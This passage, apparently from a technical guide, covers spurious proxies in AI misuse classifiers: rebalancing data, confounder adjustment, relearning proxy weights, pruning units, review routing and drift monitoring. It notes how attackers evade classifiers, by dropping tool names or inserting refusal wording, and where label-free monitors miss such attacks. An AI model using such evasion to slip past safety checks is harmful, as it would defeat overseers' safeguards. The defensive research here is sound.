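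The simulation assumes that the developer knows which feature to remove. When a method must learn this from data, the gain can be much smaller. In a similar test with coloured digits, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports 27.2% accuracy for ordinary training and 45.2% for a method that first identifies the causal structure. Both scores are below the 50% or so expected from guessing between the two classes, so even the better method was still misled by colour. A method that assumed the wrong structure did worse than ordinary training.

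The kind of shift a benchmark contains therefore matters. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) argues that many popular benchmarks make ordinary training look robust because they lack the shifts in spurious correlations that would harm it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found coherent subsets of benchmarks in which higher accuracy on familiar data did not go with higher accuracy on new data, although it did overall.

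### Which causes were missing

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the success of models that use all features to hidden causes whose distribution changes between environments. In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome rises with a feature within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that the outcome falls as the feature rises. As in Zuo and Wang's example, adding a proxy for the hidden cause improves predictions in new environments.

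Slides for the 2026 conference version, *When Shifts Happen*, compare Nastl and Hardt's three kinds of feature set. In new environments, boosted decision trees had 69.9% accuracy with strictly causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. For a neural network, the figures were 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. Using only strictly causal features was again clearly worst, but dropping only the features that are implausible as causes made little difference.

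The causes missing from a misuse classifier's features include the user's purpose and permission. The hidden-cause explanation therefore supports keeping proxies for these causes, but not artefacts such as a contractor's punctuation.

### Whether anyone was adapting

The people in Nastl and Hardt's data had little reason to change their features to influence a prediction, and could hardly change their age or place of birth. But attackers can drop a tool's name in seconds. The results on tabular data are therefore most relevant to features that users can't easily change, while Khani and Liang's worst-case test is a better guide for features that are easy to change.

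The choice also depends on whether the developer adapts the classifier. Nastl and Hardt tested their models on new groups without refitting them. Quick refitting favours keeping an unstable proxy, as in the earlier cost example. Kostin and colleagues show that knowing which feature sets might be stable can greatly reduce the number of new labels needed for refitting. In favourable cases of linear regression, that number is proportional to the number of features, instead of the number of features divided by the error the team will accept. With 50 features and an acceptable error of 0.01, that is 50 labels instead of 5,000, ignoring constants. This reduction requires plentiful old data and large differences between the candidate models.

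Automatic adaptation without labels is riskier. In one version of Zuo and Wang's census experiment, a model adjusted all its weights using simple summary statistics for each state. Its squared error in Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.78 for ordinary regression, because Alaska's statistics lay far outside the range of the training states. A method that adjusted only how much it used each feature had an error of 0.89. Even that method can learn when to rely less on a proxy only if the proxy's link to the outcome broke somewhere in the training data.

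Because the effect of removing a feature depends on the setting, developers should run the experiment on their own classifier. They should train it several times with the feature and several times without, and set each version's threshold to give the same false positive rate on ordinary traffic, so that they don't mistake the effect of a different threshold for the effect of removal. They should compare recall and false positives on a held-out source, and on requests where they have added, deleted or replaced the feature without changing whether the request is harmful. They should report results separately for requests with and without the feature.

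## Keeping a feature while limiting its influence

Such an experiment may show that a proxy helps on ordinary traffic but hurts once its link to harm changes. Besides deleting the proxy or leaving it alone, the developer can then change the training data, adjust the scores, relearn the proxy's weight after release, repair the trained model, or use the proxy only to decide which requests need a second look. With a fine-tuned model, a prompt that names the intended feature can also help, as described earlier.

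### Rebalancing the training data

If a proxy is equally common in harmful and harmless examples, it doesn't predict the label by itself, so a classifier is less likely to rely on it. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, tested this kind of balancing on a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Before balancing, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and the classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

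The number of harmless examples to add is

h/b − n,

where h is the number of harmful examples that contain the word, n is the number of all examples that contain it, and b is the overall share of harmful examples. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the training data were similar, roughly 370 of the 640 comments containing "gay" were toxic, and balancing the word would take about 3,200 more harmless examples.

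Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to balance the worst-affected terms on a list of 51. They matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained another classifier with 4,620 random passages:

| Training data | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, sentences with identity terms |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 |
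| With balancing passages | 0.959 | 0.960 |

The gain is small, but the random passages gave none, so the choice of passages mattered. The sentences with identity terms came from templates, which makes them a narrow test.

A developer who repeats this should be careful with AUC. Dixon and colleagues simulate a classifier with an AUC of 0.93 within each of three groups but 0.79 across all three, because it scores every comment about one group too high. The useful comparison is between harmless requests that contain the proxy and harmful ones that don't. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) develops more detailed measures and uses them to find subtle bias in public toxicity models.

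Identity terms still cause errors in current models. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models on hate speech templates, changing only the group that each sentence targets. All four had a balanced accuracy of at least 95%, but one missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. Two others had gaps of 4.4 and 1.6 points. No other group had a clear gap. High overall accuracy can therefore hide the problem. These results don't show that balancing fails, since nobody had balanced the models' training data for the test.

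Balancing can work very well when the developer has examples of every combination. Kim and colleagues removed a dialect gap by training on equal amounts of six varieties of English. They also tried leaving the training set unbalanced and drawing each batch equally from 12 groups, one for each combination of variety and label. Most of the improvement came from this balanced sampling, not from a more elaborate method that concentrates on the worst group. Balanced batches are useful because harmful examples in a rare dialect are hard to collect. However, all the harmful prompts came from one benchmark and all the harmless ones from a set of photo captions, so the retrained filter may have learned partly to tell the two sources apart. Balancing dialects would not remove that shortcut.

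A developer can make a proxy equally common in harmful and harmless examples without making harmful examples half of the training data. Balancing the labels is a separate choice. *TWGuard* (2026) reports that a safety classifier trained at the natural rate of unsafe text, 7.2%, had fewer false positives and slightly lower recall than one trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.

There are several ways for balancing to fail:

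- **The proxy may still work in combination.** Suppose tool names are equally common in harmful and harmless requests overall, but point to harm in English and to harmlessness in Dutch. A classifier that recognises the language can still use them. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, find that balancing often doesn't remove the unwanted dependency, and that it can interfere with other remedies. They recommend working out the causal relationships first.
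- **Balancing may remove real information.** Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing every single word is not enough, while a truly balanced dataset may lose common sense and knowledge of the world. For example, "exploit" and "neighbour's router" could each be balanced while the pair still predicts harm, but a developer would want the classifier to learn that pair.
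- **Discarding examples leaves less data.** *When More is Less* (2023) combined medical data from different hospitals and balanced them so that the hospital didn't predict the label. This often helped, but in 27% of tasks the worst group's accuracy was lower than with one hospital's data. With the size of the dataset held fixed, the figure was 16%.

Adding more varied harmless examples may be easier than balancing exactly. Two of the classifiers that Feng and colleagues tested were trained on a dataset with 5,200 extra safe responses, which explained dangers, offered other help or redirected the conversation as well as refusing. These two missed 5.6% and 4.9% of harmful responses with inserted refusal wording, and 5.3% and 3.6% with other inserted sentences. The classifiers trained on the unbalanced data did much worse. This result is encouraging, but the comparison was not controlled because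 the classifiers also differed in other ways.

All of this assumes that the developer knows which examples contain the proxy. Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, handle unlabelled proxies by using a related task that has data from several sources. They train a classifier on one source and run it on another. Among examples with the same label, those it gets right tend to differ from those it gets wrong in their unstable features. A second model learns to represent that difference and sorts the new task's examples into groups. The final classifier is trained to minimise its loss on the group where that loss is highest. In 12 controlled transfers, this method was 22.9 points more accurate than the best alternative and 0.3 points less accurate than a method that was given the proxy.

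Bao and colleagues also found that reusing a debiased model does not work as a substitute. The debiased model's internal representation still contained the unstable feature, so a new classifier built on it could learn the same shortcut.

### Adjusting for a recorded confounder

A confounder is a variable that influences both the text and the label. The type of customer could be one, since security companies use professional vocabulary and may rarely misuse a model. If the developer recorded the type of customer for the training data, they can apply a formula from causal inference called back-door adjustment:

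p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x, z) p(z).

Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, train a classifier with the confounder as an extra input. For a new text, they calculate the score once for each possible value of the confounder and average the scores, weighting each by how common that value was in training. They therefore don't need to know the confounder's value after release.

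Suppose a request with professional vocabulary has a 2% chance of being harmful if it comes from a security company and a 30% chance otherwise. If security companies sent 20% of all training requests, the adjusted score is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.4%. An ordinary classifier would also treat the vocabulary as evidence of who sent the request. If security companies sent 90% of the training requests with this vocabulary, its score would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

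The adjustment deliberately removes the influence of that clue. This is safer if attackers may start writing like professionals, but it causes more false alarms as long as they don't.

In their main experiment, Landeiro and Culotta predicted from tweets whether 6,000 users lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They varied the link between gender and city in the training and test data. A strong version of the adjustment was about 20 points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression when the link changed a lot between training and testing, and about 2 points less accurate when it didn't change. This happened because words such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of their weight, while the weights of "makeup" and "bestie" fell almost to zero because the gender input had replaced them.

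Discarding examples until gender and city were balanced worked about as well on the tweets. On film reviews, where horror was the confounder, it did about 10 points worse than the other methods because too few examples remained.

When a confounder's link to the label suddenly reversed, discarding data to balance the dataset worked better at first. Landeiro and Culotta predicted Canadian politicians' party from their speeches, and the confounder was whether they were in government. All the Liberals in the training data were in government, and all the Conservatives in the test data were. With five new labelled examples, discarding was 5 to 15 points ahead of the other methods. The adjustment overtook it at 58 examples. A misuse team that has just seen a proxy reverse might do better with a small balanced dataset until it has labelled more new requests.

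The adjustment depends on accurate labels for the confounder. When Landeiro and Culotta deliberately added errors to the gender labels, most of the benefit disappeared. Adjusting can also hurt when the confounder barely affects the text. It made predictions slightly worse for restaurant and business reviews, where gender was hard to infer from the writing.

A text's source can also be the confounder. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) adjusted for source in clinical notes from several institutions. The adjustment gave more stable results, but with simple word features it beat the baseline only when the data shifted towards the source that was rarer in training. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) uses predicted values for confounders that nobody recorded.

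To choose how strongly to adjust, a developer can create many artificial shifts by resampling the training data. Landeiro and Culotta pick the strength with the highest value of

average F1 − (1/λ) × standard deviation of F1

across those shifts. A smaller λ puts more weight on stability. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023) instead measures how steeply performance changes as the shift grows. A slope of zero means that the shift makes no difference, but a classifier that is equally bad everywhere also has a slope of zero, so the average matters as well.

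### Relearning the proxy's weight without new labels

When a proxy's link to harm changes, the stable features may contain enough information to work out the new link. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, propose an algorithm that does this with unlabelled data:

1. Run a classifier that uses only stable features on the new data, and treat its scores as provisional labels.
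2. Train a model to predict those labels from the unstable features alone.
3. Correct that model's output for the errors in the provisional labels.
4. Combine the result with the score from the stable features.

The correction in step 3 is the main idea. Imagine giving each request the provisional label "harmful" with a probability equal to its score. Let a be the share of truly harmful requests that get this label, and b the share of harmless ones. If a fraction q of the requests that name an attack tool are harmful, the share of them with the label is

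s = a·q + b·(1 − q), so q = (s − b)/(a − b).

The developer can observe s and can estimate a and b from the scores if the scores are well calibrated. For example, about 30% of requests with a score of 0.3 should be harmful.

In the earlier invented example, the content signal is the stable feature, and the share of harmful requests that name a tool has fallen from 70% to 30%. A request has a 28.8% chance of being harmful with the content signal and 0.2% without it, which gives a = 23.06% and b = 0.78%. Among requests that name a tool, s is 2.05%, so q = 1.27/22.28 = 5.7%. This equals the true share, which was 12.4% before the fall.

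Step 4 multiplies the odds of harm given each of the two features and divides by the overall odds. A request with the content signal but no tool name now gets a 22.9% probability of harm instead of 11.3%. Flagging is worthwhile above 16.7%, so the classifier starts flagging these requests without any newly labelled data.

The algorithm assumes that the two sets of features are independent given the label. Without that independence, a and b would differ between requests with and without a tool name. Suppose 10% of harmless requests that name a tool have the content signal, because professionals often mention both, while the overall share stays at 2%. The algorithm would then estimate q at 15.4%, although the true value is still 5.7%.

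It also assumes that the chance of harm given the stable features hasn't changed. This is a serious restriction for misuse, where the base rate can change. If harm fell from 1% to 0.5% of traffic, the chance of harm given the content signal would fall from 28.8% to 16.7%, and the provisional labels would be wrong from the start. A weak stable classifier also makes the correction more sensitive to errors. Here a − b is only 0.22, so the correction magnifies any error in s about 4.5 times.

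Eastwood and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic data and images:

| Test | Ordinary training | Stable features only | With the relearned proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, features independent given the label | 9.9% | 74.7% | 89.2% |
| Synthetic, features not independent | 11.6% | 74.9% | 88.6% |
| Coloured digits | 27.9% | 70.6% | 88.1% |
| Photographs | 93.0% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Sketches | 65.4% | 69.7% | 71.8% |

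The gains were large on artificial data but only two to three points on real images. On a medical dataset, all the methods performed about equally. The algorithm still worked in one case where the features were not independent, but the invented example shows that it won't always. In the first test, the ordinary model's accuracy was only 9.9% after it learned from its own predictions, so the provisional labels have to come from the stable features.

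Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration*, make a different assumption. They require a list of all the confounders, and assume that harmful and harmless inputs look the same as before once those confounders are known. Only the rate of harm for each value of a confounder may change. The new odds of harm are then

old odds × (new odds given z) / (old odds given z).

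If harm among trial accounts rises from 1% to 3%, a trial user's request that used to score 20% now scores 43%. The method can handle this change in base rate without labels. It starts with a guess at the new rates, scores the new data, recalculates the rates from the scores, and repeats.

The method matched or beat the alternatives on skin images and beat them on chest X-rays. Nguyen and colleagues criticise earlier adaptive methods for unrealistic assumptions, but they did not include the algorithm of Eastwood and colleagues in their experiments. They also concede that they don't know what happens if a confounder is missing from the list, and a list for misuse is likely to be incomplete. Neither method has been tested on users who try to mislead it. An attacker who can send many requests could distort the unlabelled data, so a developer should check a relearned weight on some labelled requests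 before using it.

### Repairing part of a trained model

Retraining a large classifier may be too expensive, or the developer may not have its training data. Feng and colleagues instead switched off the parts of trained classifiers that treated refusal wording as a sign of safety. This cut the average failure rate on one benchmark by about 79%.

The method puts an on/off switch on each attention head and neuron, two kinds of small processing unit in a language model. Without changing the model's weights, it searches for a way to divide these units into two sets. The classifier should give its normal verdicts with only the first set on and reproduce the mistaken ones with only the second set on. A penalty keeps the second set small, and the developer then switches that set off permanently. For most classifiers, the search used 300 examples of the mistake and 150 ordinary ones, and took a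 few hours on a single GPU. The method removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of the units.

The repair also worked on examples other than those Feng and colleagues used to find the units. They had inserted refusal wording only at the start of responses, but failures also fell when the wording came in the middle or at the end. On another dataset, the average failure rate fell from 17% to 4%. The classifiers still recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before.

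The results depend heavily on which units the search may remove. For one classifier, removing only neurons eliminated the failures at the start of responses, but its F1 on ordinary data fell from 76% to 42%. Removing only attention heads preserved F1 but left a failure rate of 16%. Removing some of both reduced the failure rate to 2.9% without lowering F1.

Part of the repaired classifiers' improvement may come from flagging more responses in general. On the main benchmark, average recall on unaltered responses rose from 71.6% to 76.7% while average F1 hardly changed, which implies more false alarms. One classifier's calculated precision fell from about 70% to 56%. Comparing the original and repaired versions at the same false positive rate would show how much of the gain comes from removing the shortcut.

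This approach suits a shortcut the developer can already trigger at will. It does not find unknown shortcuts or supply knowledge of harm that the model never learned. Some failures remained in the most affected models, so the developer should keep the examples of the mistake as a permanent test.

### Sending doubtful cases for a second look

In the invented example, an attacker who leaves out the tool's name gets past the classifier that requires both signals. Suppose this classifier still flags requests with both signals, but sends those with only the content signal to a reviewer. The reviewer could be a person or a more expensive model. Each review adds 0.2 to the total loss, on the scale where a false alarm adds 1 and a miss adds 5. The reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

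| Source of cost | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms when both signals appear | 990 | 990 |
| Reviews | 4,242 | 4,882 |
| Harmful requests that the reviewer misses | 1,200 | 2,800 |
| Harmless requests that the reviewer flags | 941 | 941 |
| Harmful requests without the content signal | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 17,373 | 19,613 |

Reviewing every request with the content signal would cost 20,550 in either month, so routing by the proxy is cheaper both before and after the fall. It is also cheaper than both versions without a reviewer. Flagging only when both signals appear costs 22,990 before the fall and 38,990 after it, and flagging on the content signal alone costs 29,800.

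When a harmful request has both signals, flagging it at once instead of reviewing it lowers the expected loss by 0.7, which comes from avoiding the 0.2 for the review and a 10% chance of a miss with a loss of 5. Flagging a harmless request with both signals at once raises the expected loss by 0.75, and there are 990 such requests. Routing is therefore better than reviewing everything as long as more than about 1,060 of the 8,000 harmful requests with the content signal, or about 13%, name a tool. If the proxy instead becomes more common among harmless users, routing remains better until about 26% of them name a tool.

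Even if every attacker stopped naming tools, which is beyond the limit, routing would cost 21,293, only 743 more than reviewing everything. The rule that requires both signals, with no reviewer, would then cost 50,990. Under routing, a request no longer gets through just because the proxy is absent, so attackers gain much less by removing it. The Gemini cascade works differently, sending a request to the more expensive model only when the probe's score is uncertain.

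Before the fall, adding the reviewer is worthwhile only if a review costs less than about 0.46. The reviewer also needs evidence other than the proxy. If the reviewer relied on tool names too, and so caught only 60% of the harmful requests that lack them, the cost after the fall would be 28,013, and most of the advantage over dropping the proxy would disappear. Reviewing requests that have only a tool name would cost 13,108, which is more than the 7,000 it would cost to let them through.

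A review can also be unfair even if its verdict is right. Dixon and colleagues point out that when a biased score decides which comments people check first, some authors see their comments published later than others. In the invented example, 18,810 harmless requests a month would wait for a reviewer. If the wait is long, the developer should count it as a drawback of review. The developer could also ask the user for more context, in line with Schwartz and Stanovsky's suggestion to let models abstain and interact with users. But users can easily claim to have permission, so the answer should not settle the case by itself.

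The five options suit different conditions, and a developer can combine them:

| Option | When it fits | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalance the data | The proxy is an artefact and retraining is possible | Examples with and without the proxy under both labels | The classifier uses combinations or another proxy |
| Adjust for a confounder | A recorded variable affects the text, and its link to harm may change | Accurate records for the training data | The records are noisy, or the variable barely affects the text |
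| Relearn the weight | The proxy is informative, but its link changes faster than people can label | Good stable features, calibrated scores and plenty of new data | The features are related given the label, or the base rate changes (Eastwood and colleagues); a confounder is missing (Nguyen and colleagues) |
| Repair the model | The shortcut is known and retraining is expensive | Access to the model's weights and examples that trigger the mistake | The model has learned little else, or starts to flag too much |
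| Send cases to review | The proxy is useful now, but attackers can remove it | A reviewer with other evidence and enough capacity | The reviewer relies on the same proxy, or reviews cost too much |

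## Watching for shift after release and deciding when to refit

All five options depend on how the proxy relates to harm, and tests before release can only suggest how that relationship will change. After release, the developer needs a way to notice a change and a rule for responding to it.

### What unlabelled traffic can show

Without labels, a developer can track the distribution of the classifier's scores, the number of requests it flags and how often each suspected proxy appears. Splitting these figures by language or customer type helps, because the total can hide a change in one group. None of these figures directly shows whether a proxy still accompanies harm.

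Take the invented classifier that flags only requests with both the content signal and a tool name. Two very different changes would each reduce its flags by about a quarter:

| Per month | Before | Attackers name tools less often | Fewer harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10,000 | 10,000 | 7,100 |
| Share of them that name a tool | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Requests flagged | 6,600 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
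| Requests that name a tool | 56,500 | 54,500 | 54,600 |
| Requests with the content signal | 27,800 | 27,800 | 25,600 |
| Recall | 56% | 40% | 56% |

The classifier needs a repair if attackers name tools less often, but not if there are just fewer harmful requests. We can tell the two cases apart by counting requests with the content signal, but only if that signal is as common as before among harmful requests and among harmless ones. Relearning a weight without labels, as described earlier, depends on a similar assumption about the stable features.

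Monitors that need no labels can also miss a change altogether. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on older comments from news sites and monitored it on comments from 2017. The monitors for the comments' wording, the classifier's uncertainty, its average score and the share of comments it flagged raised no alarm. The three monitors that did all used human labels. Two tracked attacks on identity groups, and the third tracked toxic comments that the classifier missed, which rose by 1.2 percentage points as a share of all comments.

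That rise doesn't prove that the classifier got worse, because the newer batch may simply have contained more toxic comments. Recall on that batch was 84.5%, close to the 85% that Xin and colleagues had aimed for on the older comments. In a second test, on hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers, recall was only 71%, and this time the monitors of scores and uncertainty raised an alarm.

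### Why a classifier can hide its own failure

Many teams get most of their labels by reviewing flagged requests, because harm is rare among the rest. In the invented example, these labels cover only requests that name a tool. After the share of harmful requests that name a tool falls to 50%, reviewers still find that 80% of flags are correct, down from 85%. They never see the extra 1,600 harmful requests a month that now get through. If the team refits the classifier on its confirmed cases, all the harmful examples will name a tool, and the classifier may rely on the name even more.

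This is a case of the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the problem as evaluating a decision system on data collected under that same system. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the areas where it occurs.

Missing labels should be easier to fill in for misuse than for medicine. Treating a patient can make it impossible to learn what would have happened otherwise, but a reviewer can still read and label a request that the classifier let through. User reports are unlikely to supply these labels, because someone who gets harmful help from a chatbot has little reason to report it.

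### How many requests to review

Suppose the team wants to detect a fall from 70% to 50% in the share of harmful requests that name a tool. That is just below the 53% at which dropping the proxy becomes cheaper. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of confirmed harmful requests needed is

n = [ (1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) / (0.7 − 0.5) ]² ≈ 44.

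Harmful requests make up 1% of traffic, so finding 44 of them means reviewing about 4,400 random requests. Among requests with the content signal, 28.8% are harmful, so finding 44 there means reviewing about 153. At the earlier cost of 0.2 per review, the first audit costs 880 and the second costs 31. An unnoticed fall to 50% costs an extra 1,190 a month.

The smaller sample is valid only if harmful requests with the content signal name a tool as often as those without it, both before and after the change. Suppose the 2,000 harmful requests without the signal all stop naming tools. The overall share falls to 56%, but the sample still shows 70%. This gap doesn't affect the choice between the two invented classifiers, because they treat those requests alike, but it would matter for a classifier that also flagged requests that name a tool but lack the signal.

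The smaller sample also can't reveal a new kind of harm that lacks the content signal, so the team should also review some of the other requests. A random sample of 500 would contain about one harmful request on average. If reviewers found none, the other requests could still include as many as 5,800 harmful ones a month, so a sample of this size can rule out only a large increase.

To estimate total harm, the team has to weight each of the two samples by the size of the group it came from. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this kind of stratified sampling. The team can use a poor classifier to form the groups, since this makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

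*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. To estimate prevalence, it samples items, favoring those with many views and high risk scores, then weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. A language model labels the sample for less than a tenth of the cost of human review. The resulting estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

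Mistakes by reviewers matter most when harm is rare. If a reviewer recognises a share r of harmful items and wrongly condemns a share f of harmless ones, Dobi and colleagues show that the measured rate of harm is

r × (true rate) + f × (1 − true rate).

These mistakes can also make an unchanged proxy appear to fail. Suppose r is 90% and f is 0.5%. In the random sample of all requests, about 35% of the "confirmed" harmful requests are harmless, and few of those name a tool. They lower the measured share of harmful requests that name a tool to 47%, although the true share is still 70%. Harm is common in the sample with the content signal, so the measured share there is 69%.

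The figure of 44 also holds only if the team knows the original 70% exactly. If the 70% comes from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample needs about 93 harmful requests, or 323 reviews. A team that repeats the test every month also has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. A 1% significance level reduces this to 11% but requires about 226 reviews a month with a known baseline.

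### A monitor that compares scores

Leong tested how quickly a monitor without labels can notice a change in the scores of four safety classifiers. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equally large reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

D = max over x of | F_new(x) − F_ref(x) |,

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 95% of the reference scores but only 60% of the new ones are at or below 0.5, D is at least 0.35. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of prompts without a shift and chose a value that about 3% of them exceeded.

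Each of the 800 test streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from another source, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or public jailbreaks. Leong counted a success if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change raised no alarm. The monitor succeeded on 694 streams (86.8%). With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream, so the 106 failures were all false alarms.

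These results do not show that the monitor detects a loss of accuracy. The prompts before the change were harmless and most of those after it were harmful, so even a classifier that scored every prompt correctly would have set off the alarm. The monitor can also miss a loss of accuracy. In a small test with 22 attack prompts that had fooled one classifier, that classifier's monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because most of the attacks scored like harmless prompts.

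The changes were also far larger than the one in the invented example, where a fall from 70% to 50% affects 2,000 requests in a million and so can't change D by more than 0.002. Leong reports alarm thresholds of 0.19 and 0.29 for one classifier, depending on the reference sample. A monthly count of flags would reveal the fall in the example much sooner, though not its cause.

Ordinary variety in traffic is another difficulty. When Leong mixed harmless chat, code and creative writing, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative mixture lowered it to 2.6%.

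After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adapt through conformal prediction, which replaces a single verdict with a set of plausible labels. The system gives each possible label a nonconformity score, which is one minus the probability the classifier assigns to that label. It sets a cutoff so that about 90% of the true labels in a calibration set score below it. A new request gets every label that scores below the cutoff, and the classifier abstains if the request gets both labels or neither.

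The 90% figure may no longer hold once the traffic changes, so Leong gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new requests. He trains a logistic regression to tell old requests from new ones and sets the weights from its output. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated the two groups perfectly, so every old example got the same minimum weight and the weighting had almost no effect. On paraphrased prompts, the sets for Llama Guard contained the true label 17.5% of the time without the weights and 19% with them.

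First reducing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 dimensions helped considerably on public jailbreaks, where coverage for Llama Guard rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. But Leong didn't measure how often the classifiers abstained, so the improvement might require many reviews. Also, the calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful, and the weights can't correct that kind of shift.

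### A monitor that estimates errors

A developer can train a second model to predict when the classifier is wrong, instead of comparing scores. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tracks the share of cases with a high predicted error, but notes that without labels it is hard to know whether the alarm stays reliable as the data change.

*Regime-Conditional Verification*, by Sandoval and Topcu, combines this idea with a way to correct verdicts. The probes mentioned earlier estimate the chance that each verdict is right, with one probe for requests the classifier labels safe and another for those it labels unsafe. The system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong and raises an alarm when low estimates become more common than in normal traffic.

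Sandoval and Topcu tested the monitor on Llama Guard 3 with ten categories of harm absent from the probes' training. Each category's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, and gave 14 false alarms on 90 streams without a shift. A monitor that compared scores also detected all 100 shifts, at a median share of 13.4%, with no false alarms. The probes' estimates therefore gave slightly earlier warnings but, given the false alarms, were not clearly better.

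An alarm leads to a repair within a fixed budget:

1. Label 300 new items and refit the probes, leaving the classifier unchanged.
2. Test the result on 300 other labelled items.
3. Accept it if recall and the false positive rate are no more than 5 percentage points worse than before the shift.
4. Otherwise label another 300 items and try again, up to four times, then fine-tune the classifier.

The refitted probes passed in 79 of 100 cases, 64 of them at the first attempt, and the median number of labels used was 600. But in 35 of the 79 cases, the refitted probes had no better recall than the old ones on the same test, so some of the old probes may not have needed repair. The recall estimates also had standard errors of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the tolerance.

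In five longer trials, Sandoval and Topcu introduced one category after another. After each repair, they added the latest attacks to the monitor's reference for normal traffic. Two trials ended with a new category that never set off an alarm, so there was no audit to show whether the new attacks were getting past the classifier. The trials used simulated shifts and labels from a language model, but this problem seems likely in practice too. A team should therefore audit on a schedule as well as after alarms.

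### When the underlying model changes

A probe can fail even if users and attackers behave as before, because it depends on another model's activations. When a company updates that model, the same request can produce different activations.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a logistic regression to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings, or numerical representations, of small Qwen models. They then simulated drift by altering the embeddings of the test comments, without updating any model. The AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, which is no better than chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. A dashboard that tracked average confidence would therefore have shown only a mild decline.

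Sahoo and colleagues describe the drift that caused this as a rotation of about one degree, but their formula for random noise implies about 31 degrees. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, while the embedding has a length of 1. In another version, they added the same vector to every embedding. This should change all the scores by nearly the same amount and barely affect their ranking, so the formula does not explain why the AUC collapsed there too.

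Real updates did far less damage in a test by Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model from the same developer and a reasoning model trained on another model's outputs. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but changes in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on one set of prompts and from −0.015 to +0.053 on another. Unlike random noise, these updates mostly preserved the differences between prompts that the probes relied on.

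All the successors came from the same base model as the probe. Alpman (2026) notes in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* that switching to another vendor or architecture typically requires new labels. Fine-tuning can also make a probe outdated. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes that describe each activation by its similarity to a set of reference texts withstood fine-tuning better than standard probes.

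Before switching models, the developer should run the new model on a stored set of labelled requests, which needs no new labels because the texts haven't changed. They should check recall and the false positive rate at the current threshold as well as the AUC, because an update can shift every score without changing the AUC.

### Choosing the smallest repair that works

A fall in performance doesn't always mean that refitting will help, since new requests may just be harder to classify. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) therefore compares a model trained on old data with one trained on new data, testing both on held-out new data. In the terms used earlier, this comparison measures the transfer error and leaves out the unavoidable uncertainty. The new model was significantly better overall in 9.7% of 1,010 prediction tasks, and significantly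 better for some subgroup in 93.0%. The search for subgroups could use the outcome to define them, which makes an affected one easier to find. Still, a misuse team should make the comparison separately for requests with and without each suspected proxy.

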